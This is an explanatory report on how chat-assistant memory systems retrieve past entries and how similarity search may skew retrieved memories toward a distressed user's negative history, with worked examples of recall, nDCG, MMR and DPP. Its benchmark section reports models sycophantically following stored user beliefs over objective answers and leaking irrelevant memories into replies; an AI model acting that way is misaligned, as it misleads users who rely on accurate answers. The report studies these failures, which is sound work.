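# Diversity-aware and valence-balanced retrieval for assistant memory

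## How an assistant chooses which memories to use

Long-term memory lets chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. The language model itself keeps nothing between conversations, so separate software stores text about the user, selects some of it when a new message arrives, and gives the selection to the model along with the message. Most published designs select by similarity, choosing the stored texts closest in meaning to the message.

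Similarity search works well for a question like "what is my sister's dog called?" A message written in distress is harder. If a user writes that they are useless at their job, the message may resemble what they wrote about an earlier failure, and the search may then return their failures and leave out their successes. Psychologists describe a similar pattern in people, who more easily recall memories that match their present mood. The software equivalent, mood-congruent retrieval, favours entries whose valence matches the user's mood. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience or a text is (negative, neutral or positive), and tone is the valence that a text expresses.

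Designers can penalise repetition among the selected memories, sample across time and tone, rewrite the message in neutral words before the search, or reorder the results so that they represent the user's history as a whole. All of these remedies make the selected memories somewhat less similar to the message, so evaluating them requires measuring both the loss of relevance and the change in emotional balance.

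### From a past chat to a prompt

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, divides a memory system's work into indexing, retrieval and reading. In practice these stages break down into about six steps.

The system first stores memory entries, each of which is one item about a user: a past message, a session, a summary or an extracted fact. Wu and colleagues got better answers from GPT-4o when they stored conversations round by round (one user message with its reply) than when they stored whole sessions. Replacing the text with summaries or extracted facts lowered accuracy because details were lost, but extracted facts helped with questions that drew on several sessions.

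An embedding model then turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with related meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The system computes each entry's embedding once and stores it. When Wu and colleagues indexed sessions or rounds by the text itself, they embedded only the user's side of the conversation. Their search therefore compared each new question with the user's own wording, whatever its tone, without the assistant's calmer replies mixed in.

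When a new message arrives, the same model embeds it too. This message is the query. The usual measure of closeness between the query *q* and an entry *m* is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The score is a single number for the whole text. Subject, phrasing and possibly tone all affect it, and their effects can't be separated using the score alone.

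Top-k retrieval takes the k entries most similar to the query, with no other criterion. Designers keep k small partly because models differ in how much retrieved text they can handle. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the small model Llama 3.1 8B did much worse once the retrieved text passed about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while GPT-4o kept improving beyond 20,000.

Some systems add a reranking step, in which they fetch a larger pool of candidates and then reorder it or select the final k by a further criterion, such as a penalty on repetition. Neutral rewriting happens earlier and changes the query itself.

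Finally, the system inserts the selected entries into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Wu and colleagues sorted the entries by date, so the prompt did not show how they ranked by similarity. Even when the researchers supplied exactly the right sessions, a poor choice of format and reading instructions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

For example, a user might write, "I ruined the presentation again, I'm useless at this job." Suppose the system has room for three memories (k = 3) and six candidates to choose from.

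| Entry | Content | Tone | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | March presentation went badly | negative | 0.84 |
| B | The same event, retold in March | negative | 0.82 |
| D | June criticism of a budget sheet | negative | 0.76 |
| C | April presentation praised | positive | 0.72 |
| E | February request for a slide template | neutral | 0.70 |
| F | January course completed | positive | 0.62 |

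Top-k retrieval returns A, B and D. All three are negative, and A and B describe the same event, so the model receives three memories about two bad days. The April presentation, the best evidence against "again", is left out because it scores 0.04 below the cutoff.

### Measuring relevance

The two most common measures of retrieval quality both require someone to label in advance which entries a good answer needs. Recall@k is the share of those entries that appear among the k retrieved, regardless of order. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives more credit to needed entries nearer the top of the list. With labels of 1 (needed) and 0 (not needed), an entry at position *i* contributes its label divided by log₂(*i* + 1). The sum over the k positions is the DCG, and dividing it by the DCG of the best possible ordering gives the nDCG, a value between 0 and 1.

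Suppose a labeller decides that a helpful reply to the invented query requires A and D, the two distinct setbacks. Top-k retrieval found both, so recall@3 is 1. They are at positions 1 and 3, so the DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, compared with 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 for the ideal order, and the nDCG is 0.92. Now suppose a second labeller decides that a helpful reply requires A and C, the presentation that failed and the one that went well. Recall@3 drops to 0.5 and nDCG to 0.61, although the retrieved list is the same. Labels for a factual question are rarely in dispute, but for a message like this one, both the labels and the relevance scores computed from them depend on the labeller's judgement about what would help the person.

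Without relevance labels, relevance can be estimated by mean similarity to the query, which for A, B and D is (0.84 + 0.82 + 0.76) / 3 = 0.807. This measure is biased toward top-k retrieval, which picks the entries most similar to the query. Any other three entries from the pool must score lower, even if they serve the user better. Recall and nDCG, by contrast, can rise as well as fall. A design's relevance loss is how much lower it scores than top-k retrieval on the same pool, and since that depends on the relevance measure, it is worth checking which one was used.

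LongMemEval gives an idea of typical retrieval scores. Human annotators marked where each answer was located, and the larger version of the benchmark pairs each question with 500 sessions, about 1.5 million tokens. When each round was stored as an entry and indexed by its own text, recall@5 was 0.582 and nDCG@5 was 0.481. When Wu and colleagues added extracted facts to the indexed text, recall@5 rose to 0.644 and nDCG@5 to 0.498, and GPT-4o's accuracy with five retrieved entries rose from 0.615 to 0.657. Ordinary top-k search therefore missed a good part of the needed material even without a diversity requirement. Recall and accuracy rose by about six and four points respectively, which roughly suggests how much accuracy might fall if recall dropped by a similar amount. However, the questions were factual, and the benchmark has no labels for tone.

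### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Public information only partly shows how closely this pipeline matches the assistants that people use. OpenAI started a small test of memory in ChatGPT on February 13, 2024, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). That version kept a list of saved memories, which were details that users asked it to keep or that it picked up itself. On April 10, 2025, OpenAI extended the feature to all of a user's past conversations, at first for paying users, and on June 3, 2025, it started to give free users a lighter version.

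The 2025 extension relied on a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, this process synthesises a memory state from many conversations, and later conversations draw on it. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) dates a redesigned version to June 4, 2026. The redesigned version relies on dreaming, whereas its predecessor combined dreaming with the saved list.

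ChatGPT also searches past chats. Business Today's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT with smarter history search and memory* (2026) reported that in January 2026 OpenAI improved ChatGPT's ability to find specific details in them, and that any past chat used in an answer now appears as a clickable source. ChatGPT does not search every time; it looks for context when this is likely to improve a response, according to the October 2026 copy of OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. "Fast answers", which OpenAI introduced on April 22, 2026 for common information questions, use neither past chats nor memory, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

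Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began with the opposite approach. In August 2025 it launched a feature that searches past chats when the user asks, without keeping a standing profile of the user, according to Business Today's *Anthropic adds chat history recall to Claude* (2025). The August 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the search as retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching text and placing it in the prompt, and says each search appears in the conversation as a tool call. Claude now also has a memory, which it saves as individual topics while the user chats.

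Willison (2026) writes in *llm-memory*, a feed of his blog posts, that he first assumed ChatGPT searched old conversations for each reply. In May 2025 he concluded from another researcher's investigation that it kept a detailed summary and inserted it at the start of every new chat. In September 2025 he asked Claude to list its tools. Two of them concerned past chats, one for searching them for relevant context and one for listing recent chats by date.

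These routes could produce an emotional imbalance in different ways. Neither a list ordered by date nor a standing summary depends on the wording of the current message, but the summary's balance depends on what the background process recorded. Only the search compares past text with the current request, and even then the model writes the search terms, which may differ from the user's words. Neither company's help page explains how search results are ranked or describes their emotional mix. The similarity problem is therefore well defined for published memory systems, but for ChatGPT and Claude it remains a plausible conjecture about one of several routes.

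### How much memories in the prompt change answers

Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that retrieved memories affect a model's responses considerably, so an emotional imbalance among those memories may matter. However, both benchmarks test beliefs, preferences and facts, not tone.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 samples, each a set of memories with a question. Of these, 200 tested for leakage, where a memory from one part of life distorts an answer about another, and 200 tested for sycophancy, where the model defers to a belief stored about the user when the question calls for an objective answer. The last 100 required the model to use a memory properly. Each sample held between 4 and 16 memories, with an average of 10, and in the main test the model received all of them, so no retrieval took place. A language model judged the answers. For leakage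 and sycophancy, each model answered each question three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure.

The median model failed 53% of the leakage samples, 97.8% of the sycophancy samples and 16.5% of the samples where memory should have helped. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates for leakage (4.0%) and sycophancy (59.0%).

These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues generated the samples with a search procedure that rewarded combinations on which models failed, then kept the ones that also made other models fail. They regard the sycophancy scenarios as close to real deployment risk, but the same procedure produced those too. Counting a sample as a failure if one of three attempts failed raises the rates further. In the controls, leakage failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when the researchers swapped memory sets at random between samples, and sycophancy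 fell substantially when they switched memory off. So the failures depended on what the particular memories contained.

A smaller experiment in the same paper did use similarity search. The researchers admitted only memories whose cosine similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0 to 0.60, average leakage failures fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. At the strictest threshold, the assistant avoided leakage and sycophancy mostly because it had hardly any memories left. Using a separate language model to pick the memories reduced leakage failures from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use helpful memories from 19% to 27%, but hardly changed sycophancy. A stored belief can be relevant to a question and still bias the answer, so a relevance filter is unlikely to remove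 it. The same would hold for entry A in the invented example.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven complete memory systems with two models on five tasks. The systems had to extract memories from simulated dialogues and retrieve them later. In one task, they answered objective questions in the presence of a related but misleading user memory. Accuracy on this task is the percentage of correct answers, and the sycophancy rate is the percentage of answers that followed the memory.

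| Setting | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B sycophancy | DeepSeek-V4-Flash accuracy | DeepSeek-V4-Flash sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.12 | 27.43 | 74.33 | 18.67 |
| NaiveRAG (plain retrieval) | 34.00 | 46.00 | 59.33 | 37.67 |
| Range over all seven systems | 26.00–36.00 | 44.47–64.67 | 56.33–63.37 | 32.00–42.67 |

Every memory system made both models less accurate and more inclined to follow the user's remembered view. But memory helped on the task that called for personal advice, where the system A-Mem raised Qwen3-8B's score to 55.33, from 45.67 with the full dialogue.

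In another task, Xiang and colleagues placed a user's memory in conflict with verified evidence from the same history and sorted the cases by what the system had retrieved. With Mem0 and Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 70.0% when the system retrieved only the evidence, 36.36% when it retrieved both, and 6.49% when it retrieved only the memory. (The 70.0% rests on few cases, about 3% of the total.) A-Mem retrieved both every time and reached 25.91%. Retrieving the evidence along with the memory therefore helped, but the model often did not use it. Adding the praised April presentation to the prompt would give the model the better evidence without ensuring that the reply draws on it.

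Instructing DeepSeek-V4-Flash to treat memory with caution improved its accuracy on the conflict task by 31.6 points when it had the full dialogue and by 9.8 points with A-Mem. But the instruction lowered its accuracy on personal advice by 13 to 21 points in every setting.

Three gloomy memories seem likely to make a reply gloomier, as a false memory makes an answer less accurate, because these models readily follow what is in the prompt. But this is an inference about mood from how memories affect a model's beliefs.

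### Emotional skew and its three sources

Emotional skew is the share of negative entries among those retrieved, minus their share in a stated comparison set:

skew = (negative entries retrieved / k) − (share of negative entries in the comparison set)

The skew depends on which set of entries the retrieved ones are compared with. In the invented example, all three retrieved entries are negative, a share of 1.00. Three of the six entries in the candidate pool are negative, so the skew against the pool is 1.00 − 0.50 = +0.50. The user's whole history is 20% negative, 50% neutral and 30% positive, so the skew against the history is 1.00 − 0.20 = +0.80.

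Both figures are correct, but each means little without its comparison set. The difference of 0.30 arose when the system formed the pool, because the six entries nearest to the query were already more negative than the history they came from. A designer who tests a reranking step and reports skew against the pool alone will miss this difference. The whole history is a stricter standard, but it includes entries about recipes and train times that nobody would want in a reply about a presentation.

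When k is 3, the retrieved entries can be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% negative, so no selection matches a history that is 20% negative. With k this small, skew is useful mainly as an average over many queries. Positive skew is also not always a fault. If the user had asked what went wrong in March, entries A and B would be the right ones to return.

Skew can come from at least three places, and each needs a different fix. One is the memory store. People may turn to an assistant more on bad days, and a program that extracts memories may be more likely to keep a dramatic complaint than an uneventful afternoon. If 10% of the user's days were bad but 20% of the entries are negative, retrieval that matched the store perfectly would still double the share of bad days. Both skew figures above would miss this because they use the store as their baseline. Company policy may skew the store the other way.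 Anthropic says Claude's memory leaves out health and other sensitive subjects by default, and in 2024 OpenAI described steps to keep ChatGPT from recording health details unless asked. Such rules presumably remove some painful material, so it is hard to guess from outside which way any deployed store is skewed.

Skew can also come from subjects that a person raises mostly when upset. Suppose another user has mentioned a brother in ten entries, eight of them negative and written after a quarrel. A search that matched only on subject would return about 80% negative entries for any message about the brother. The skew is +0.60 relative to a history that is 20% negative, but zero relative to the ten entries about the brother. Rewriting the message in neutral language would not change this, because the message's wording did not cause the skew.

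The remaining source is the emotional wording of the query. If embeddings reflect tone as well as subject, "ruined" and "useless" draw the search toward entries with similar language. This may be why entry D, about a budget sheet, outranks entry C, about a presentation, in the invented ranking. But the user also wrote "useless at this job", and criticism at work is arguably on that subject, so D might have ranked where it did for its content alone. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing texts that have the same subject but differ in tone.

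## Whether similarity search picks up the user's mood

Film reviews come close to such a comparison, because they share a broad subject but differ in whether the writer liked the film. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Naser Moghadasi, 2026) used them to test eleven embedding models released between 2021 and 2026. A simple classifier could identify tone from every model's embeddings, but tone had little effect on cosine similarity. In about half of the models, the effect was still large enough to group texts of the same tone together in a ranking.

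### Tone in the embedding and tone in the score

The sentences came from two English collections, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, which label each sentence positive or negative. For each collection, Naser Moghadasi trained a linear probe on the embeddings of 4,000 sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding and predicts "positive" if the sum passes a threshold. If such a simple rule works, the embedding must contain information about whether the sentence is positive or negative in an accessible form. On SST-2, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time, accuracy ranged from 77.4% for MiniLM, a small model from 2021, to 91.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a much larger one from 2025.

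A memory search uses cosine similarity, though, and no probe. To measure how far tone affects the similarity score itself, Naser Moghadasi defined the Attribute Alignment Gap (AAG):

AAG = (mean cosine similarity of pairs with the same label) − (mean cosine similarity of pairs with different labels)

An AAG of 0 means a negative sentence is, on average, no closer to other negative sentences than to positive ones. The AAG ranged from 0.003 to 0.064 across the eleven models and both collections.

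The two results are compatible because the probe can give more weight to the directions that carry tone, while cosine similarity adds up contributions from every direction in the embedding space. Naser Moghadasi calculated how much of the total variation among embeddings lies along the direction from the average negative embedding to the average positive one. The share was 2.4% for MiniLM, 4.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, 6.6% for Microsoft's Harrier-0.6B and 6.7% for E5-large. The rest reflects subject, phrasing and other differences between sentences.

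The cause is probably training. Embedding models learn from pairs of related texts, such as a title and its article or a question and its answer, which mostly share a topic. Training on such pairs does little to teach a model to separate a superb film from a dreadful one. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) similarly notes that a common scale for rating semantic similarity gives two texts credit for sharing a topic and largely ignores negation. *BRENT* (2023), a study of a Norwegian language model, notes that a search prompted by a negative review of a television could return a positive review of some other device.

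### Why a small gap can still change the results

The title of Naser Moghadasi's paper calls the models "affect-blind", which is a stronger claim than the paper's results support. Entries are ranked by similarity score, so a small difference can change the order when candidates score close together. In the invented example, the praised April presentation missed the top three by 0.04, which is within the range of the measured gaps.

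The scale of the AAG also makes small values hard to interpret. When the two classes are equally large, the AAG equals half the squared distance between the average positive embedding and the average negative one. The 0.029 measured for Qwen3-Embedding-4B therefore corresponds to a distance of about 0.24, where identical embeddings are 0 apart and opposite ones are 2 apart. Models also differ in how widely their similarity scores spread, as Naser Moghadasi acknowledges, so the same AAG can affect one model's rankings much more than another's.

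Another test in the paper supports the same conclusion. On news articles with topic labels, three of the models had AAGs of only 0.020 to 0.080 for topic, even though they clearly pick up topic. For positive, neutral and negative tweets, the AAG was 0.005 to 0.016, about a fifth to a quarter of each model's AAG for topic. For tweets sorted into four emotions, it was 0.013 to 0.034, roughly half the AAG for topic. These ratios are rough because the tests use different texts, but they suggest that tone affects the similarity score, though less than topic does.

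Measuring the ranking itself is more useful for memory retrieval. Naser Moghadasi used each test sentence in turn as a query, ranked all the others by cosine similarity and counted a result as correct if it had the same label as the query. The score is mean average precision (MAP), which takes the share of correct results down to each correct result, averages these shares for each query, and then averages over all queries. A perfect ranking scores 100. With two labels that are about equally common, a random order scores about 50.

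| Model (year) | Probe accuracy | AAG | Variation along the sentiment direction | MAP | MAP with sentiment head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-large (2024) | 82.2 | 0.005 | – | 54.4 | 79.6 |
| MiniLM (2021) | 77.4 | 0.015 | 2.4% | 54.8 | 66.2 |
| Jina-v5-small (2026) | 86.2 | 0.039 | – | 63.2 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B (2025) | 91.3 | 0.029 | 4.3% | 64.3 | 90.3 |
| E5-large (2022) | 89.7 | 0.023 | 6.7% | 72.2 | 90.1 |
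| mxbai-large (2024) | 87.0 | 0.064 | – | 73.0 | 88.4 |
| Harrier-0.6B (2026) | 90.8 | 0.034 | 6.6% | 73.6 | 91.8 |

The table shows SST-2 results for seven of the models, and a dash means the paper gives no figure. Arctic-large and MiniLM ranked sentences by tone hardly better than chance. E5-large, mxbai-large and Harrier-0.6B were almost halfway between chance and perfect separation, and two models outside the table scored 69.4 and 73.0. So five of the eleven models clearly ranked sentences with matching tone higher, without being instructed to.

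Of the four models with a published figure for how much variation lies along the sentiment direction, the two with the larger shares also had the higher MAP. Six or seven percent is a large share for one direction, since Harrier-0.6B has 1,024 dimensions and an average direction in such a space holds about 0.1% of the variation. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern could plausibly explain why E5-large matches tone much more than MiniLM when their AAGs are similar.

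Neither model size nor age predicts the result well. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower MAP than E5-large, which is smaller and three years older. A model's mode can matter as much as the choice of model. Switching Jina-v5-small from its retrieval setting to its classification setting raised its MAP from 63.2 to 73.8, while its AAG hardly changed (0.039 to 0.043). A memory system's tendency to match tone may therefore depend on a component that its designers chose for other reasons.

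### Making the search more sensitive to tone

Naser Moghadasi also trained a sentiment head, a small network that converts an existing embedding into a new one of 128 numbers. Training on the 4,000 labelled sentences moved those with the same label closer together and took seconds on an ordinary processor. The embedding model did not change, so a system would not have to recompute its stored embeddings.

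The head raised MAP by 9.8 to 26.0 points and multiplied the AAG by a factor of 7 to 61. After training, 85.5% to 96.7% of the variation lay along the sentiment direction, and the embeddings lost most other information as a result. On STS-B, a standard test of how well similarity scores match human judgements of how close two sentences are in meaning, the correlation (times 100) fell from 82.0 to 44.4 for MiniLM, from 87.7 to 47.0 for E5-large and from 82.5 to 42.4 for Harrier-0.6B. Joining the new embedding to the original one kept more of the meaning, with scores of 79.6, 75.7 and 78.1 respectively.

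Turning up the sentiment direction helps a shop find complaints, but it would make the problem worse for a distressed user, since a negative message would retrieve negative memories more reliably. Some memory systems add an emotion score to the search specifically to match tone in this way. The experiment shows that a designer can change how much tone counts without replacing the embedding model. Turning the sentiment direction down might reduce tone matching, but Naser Moghadasi tested only turning it up, so the effect on relevance is unknown.

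All of this comes from a preprint by one author at a company, BrightMind AI. The main results rest on English film reviews labelled only positive or negative, and none of the texts form a person's history. A negative sentence about a film is a judgement of the film and may not reflect the reviewer's mood. The MAP figures may overstate the influence of tone, because film reviews vary less in topic than a history that ranges from recipes to family quarrels. They may also understate it, because "I'm useless" may be a much stronger signal than a lukewarm remark about a plot. MAP also covers the whole ranking, whereas an assistant uses only the first few results.

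### How subject matter brings mood with it

Suppose an embedding model registered no tone at all. A distressed user could still get mostly distressing memories, because mood affects what people write about. If a search matches subject only, the expected share of negative entries among the results is

Σ (chance that the user's message is about subject *s*) × (share of negative entries on subject *s*)

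with the sum taken over all subjects. Take another invented history that is 20% negative. Work setbacks make up 10% of the entries, and 80% of those are negative. Of the remaining entries, about 13% are negative. On an average day, 10% of the user's messages concern work setbacks, and the search returns 20% negative entries, the same as the history. On bad days, 60% of the messages concern work setbacks. The share of negative results rises to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 13%, or about 53%, and the emotional skew against the history is +0.33. No emotional word in any message contributed to it.

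The argument assumes that people in low spirits bring up subjects with unhappy histories, and that similarity search follows the subject closely. The first assumption seems likely, but this report has no measurement of it. There is good evidence for the second. *Madeleine* (Shi, 2026), a study of memory retrieval for chat assistants, reports a test in which Qwen3-Embedding-4B was used to retrieve personal facts about a user. The fact was among the top ten results for 96.8% of questions that asked about it directly, but for only 5.6% of questions where it was relevant but not mentioned.

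Shi gives an example that applies well to low mood. A user once told the assistant that learning to say no had reduced her stress, and months later she writes that she accepted a project anyway and is exhausted. The earlier remark is probably the most useful memory the assistant has, but it shares no subject or wording with the new message, so a similarity search is likely to miss it and return other entries about projects and exhaustion. A search by subject therefore returns the unhappy entries on that subject and misses encouraging ones on other subjects.

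Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, come closest to measuring this effect with emotional wording removed. They built 8,030 simulated memories from Reddit comments, each labelled with one of eleven emotions. A language model had rewritten every comment as a plain statement of fact. They then asked 1,103 questions, each about one of the memories, and retrieved the single closest memory by embedding similarity.

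The search found the right memory for 71.6% of the questions and a wrong one for the other 313. Of the wrong ones, 107 (34%) had the same emotion label as the right one. If the wrong results had been random, about 14% would have matched, given how common each emotion was in the collection. For questions about sad memories, 14 of the 31 wrong results were also sad, although sad memories made up only 7.7% of the collection. So searching by content alone seems to return memories with the same emotion much more often than chance would.

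The evidence is only suggestive. Under the rewriting instructions, a thank-you to a friend becomes a statement that someone expresses gratitude to a friend, which loses the warmth but still describes an emotional act. Another language model wrote the questions from the original comments, and although it was told not to name the emotion, some of the tone may have carried over. The comments also come from many people, while the argument is about the subjects one person keeps returning to.

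A message's vocabulary reflects both its subject and its tone. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) compared pairs of documents that differed in one controlled respect, using 250 queries for each test. Retrieval models gave higher scores to documents that spelled a name exactly as the query did, and to documents that repeated the name. The study used older models and factual queries, but a message containing "useless" and "ruined" might likewise score as more similar to past complaints just because it shares words with them. *EmoRAG* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) found that an emoticon at the start of a query almost always retrieved unrelated texts that the researchers had planted with the same emoticon, but an emoticon placed only at the end, where people usually put them, had little effect.

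### A paired test with political lean and dialect

A proper test of wording keeps the subject fixed and changes how the person asks. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, using political lean instead of mood. They searched about 17,000 news articles, grouped by story, with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles in each group. For 1,000 stories, a language model wrote 3,723 pairs of short queries, one from a left-leaning asker and one from a right-leaning asker. Both queries in a pair concerned the same story and the same aspect of it, such as fairness or economics. The median query lengths for the two sides were 138 and 139 characters.

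For each query, the researchers calculated the lean of the top ten results:

lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

They then subtracted the lean for the left-leaning query from the lean for the right-leaning one. If the asker's politics had no effect on the results, the difference would average zero. For the six retrievers they tested, it averaged between 0.023 and 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so the average difference is equivalent to one such replacement for every four to nine pairs of queries.

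In a second experiment, the researchers took 4,999 health questions in mainstream American English and produced versions with features of African American Language, a dialect. Each retriever had to find the doctor's original answer among 112,165 answers. The researchers scored each result as 1 divided by the answer's rank, so first place scores 1 and tenth place 0.1. Every retriever ranked the answer lower for the dialect versions than for the original questions.

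| Retriever | Political gap | Political gap after vocabulary control | Dialect gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| BM25 (word matching only) | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.024 |

The vocabulary control was meant to test whether the retrievers responded to more than individual words. Tang and colleagues scored each query by how typical its words were of left-leaning or right-leaning queries, then estimated what the gap would be if both queries in a pair had the same score. Most of the gap remained, and they concluded that the political effect goes beyond surface vocabulary. However, BM25, in the bottom row of the table, compares only words, so its entire gap must come from them,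 yet the control removed barely a tenth of it. A control that misses so much of a pure word effect can't show that the embedding models respond to anything beyond words. A linear probe did recover political lean from the query embeddings, but the researchers describe this as a precondition for such an effect, not proof of it.

The paired queries also differ in content as well as attitude. In one published example, both queries are about fairness and a higher minimum wage, but the left-leaning one mentions poverty and the right-leaning one mentions lost jobs. An article about lost jobs is a better answer to the right-leaning query, whoever asks it. Messages written in different moods will often differ in the same way. "Why do I always ruin presentations?" and "How did my presentations go this year?" are requests for different information, so some of the difference in what they retrieve would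 be correct.

The dialect experiment comes closer to changing only the wording. However, the artificial rewriting added some noise, and Tang and colleagues say it probably exaggerates the effect. Translating the dialect questions back into mainstream English helped only the weaker retrievers and did not eliminate the gap.

With real questions from two Reddit forums, one for asking liberals and one for asking conservatives, the five embedding models again favoured articles that matched the asker's lean, by 0.024 to 0.062. The gap remained statistically significant for three of the models after the vocabulary control. The questions were not paired, so liberals and conservatives may have asked about different topics.

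If emotional wording has an effect of similar size, it would change only an occasional entry in a list of ten, a much smaller effect than subject matter had in the invented history above. But the news collection was balanced story by story, unlike a person's memories of a difficult job. Embeddings may also register mood more or less strongly than political lean.

### The direct test

No published study appears to have tested whether a calm message and an upset message about the same event retrieve memories that differ in tone from the same person's stored history. Two recent benchmarks cover parts of this question. *ENPMR-Bench* (2026) gives a language model a distressed user's profile and memories and tests whether it recalls one that suits the person's underlying need, but it doesn't vary how the user words the message. *TEMPER* (2026) pairs emotional with neutral wording, but for reasoning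 problems that involve no retrieval.

The test would be simple, given histories with tone labels. In the invented example, the upset message returned entries A, B and D, all negative, for a skew of +0.80 against the history. If a calm message about the same presentation returned A, B and C, of which two are negative, the skew would be 0.67 − 0.20 = +0.47. The difference of 0.33 would be the effect of the wording, and the +0.47 would remain even when the user wrote calmly. A designer could average the two numbers over many users and messages to decide whether to work on the query or on the selection of results.

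## Maximal marginal relevance: avoiding repeated memories

A designer working on the selection can start with its most obvious fault: in the invented example, entry B repeats entry A. In 1998, Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein published a remedy for repetitive search results called maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which lowers a candidate's score if it resembles entries already chosen. MMR takes no account of tone, so it reduces emotional skew only when the entries it removes happen to be negative.

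### How the rule works

MMR fills the list one place at a time. If *S* is the set of entries chosen so far, each remaining entry *m* has the score

MMR(*m*) = λ × sim(*q*, *m*) − (1 − λ) × max sim(*m*, *s*)

where the maximum runs over the entries *s* in *S*, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. The first part rewards similarity to the query. The second part subtracts the similarity to whichever chosen entry is closest.

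The system first selects the entry most similar to the query, because *S* is still empty. It then scores the remaining entries, adds the best one to *S*, and repeats until *S* has k entries. The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best entry at each step and never revises an earlier choice. With λ = 1, the penalty disappears and MMR gives the same list as top-k retrieval.

The table applies the rule to the invented example with λ = 0.5. MMR takes A first, since A is closest to the message.

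| Entry | Similarity to the query | Similarity to A | Similarity to D | Score after A | Score after A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (the same failure, retold) | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.065 | −0.065 |
| D (criticism of a budget sheet) | 0.76 | 0.60 | – | 0.080 | chosen |
| C (April presentation praised) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.55 | −0.080 | −0.080 |
| E (request for a slide template) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
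| F (course completed) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

MMR returns A, D and F, which removes the repeat. One of the three memories is now positive, so the skew relative to the user's history falls from +0.80 to +0.47. Mean similarity to the query falls from 0.807 to 0.74. For the labeller who wanted A and D, recall stays at 1 and nDCG rises from 0.92 to 1 because D moves up to second place. For the labeller who wanted A and C, neither measure changes.

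C, the relevant success, now has the lowest score. Like A, it concerns a presentation at work, and MMR penalizes that similarity as repetition. Changing λ would not help. D always ranks above C because it is closer to the message and less similar to A. Whenever λ is high enough to put D second, even the repeat, B, outranks C for third place.

### Choosing the whole set at once

Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *Constrained Dominant Sets for Multimodal Document Question Answering*, object that MMR's first choice constrains every later one. Several alternatives score whole sets of entries instead. The best known is the determinantal point process (DPP), which makes sets of similar entries improbable. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling DPPs for RAG*, give the probability of choosing a set *Y* as

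P(*Y*) = det(L_Y) / det(L + I)

where L is a matrix of similarities between the candidates, L_Y is the part of it that covers *Y*, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant measures the squared volume that the embeddings in *Y* span, which is close to zero when two of them point in nearly the same direction. For two entries with cosine similarity *c* it equals 1 − *c*². A and B therefore score 0.10, A and C 0.23, and A and D 0.64.

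Many versions also weight each entry by its relevance to the query. No known method finds the best set quickly in a large pool, so most systems also build a DPP selection greedily. With similarity to the query as the relevance weight, greedy selection returns A, D and E from the invented pool. C now ranks above the repeat but still isn't selected.

Sun and colleagues tested DPPs on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles that each need two to four pieces of evidence. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B and four passages chosen from a pool of 20, top-k retrieval had a recall of 0.453 and a plain DPP had 0.205. The plain DPP ignored the query once the pool was fixed, so it chose passages only for how much they differed from each other. Weighting by a reranker's relevance scores narrowed the gap, with a recall of 0.629 for top-k and 0.483 for the DPP.

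The researchers then trained a small network to adjust the embeddings before selection, using questions with known evidence. This raised recall to 0.594 without the reranker and 0.691 with it. The network had learned which passages complement one another in this benchmark. For assistant memory, a designer would need similar training examples, such as a failure and a success on the same subject that both belong in a good reply.

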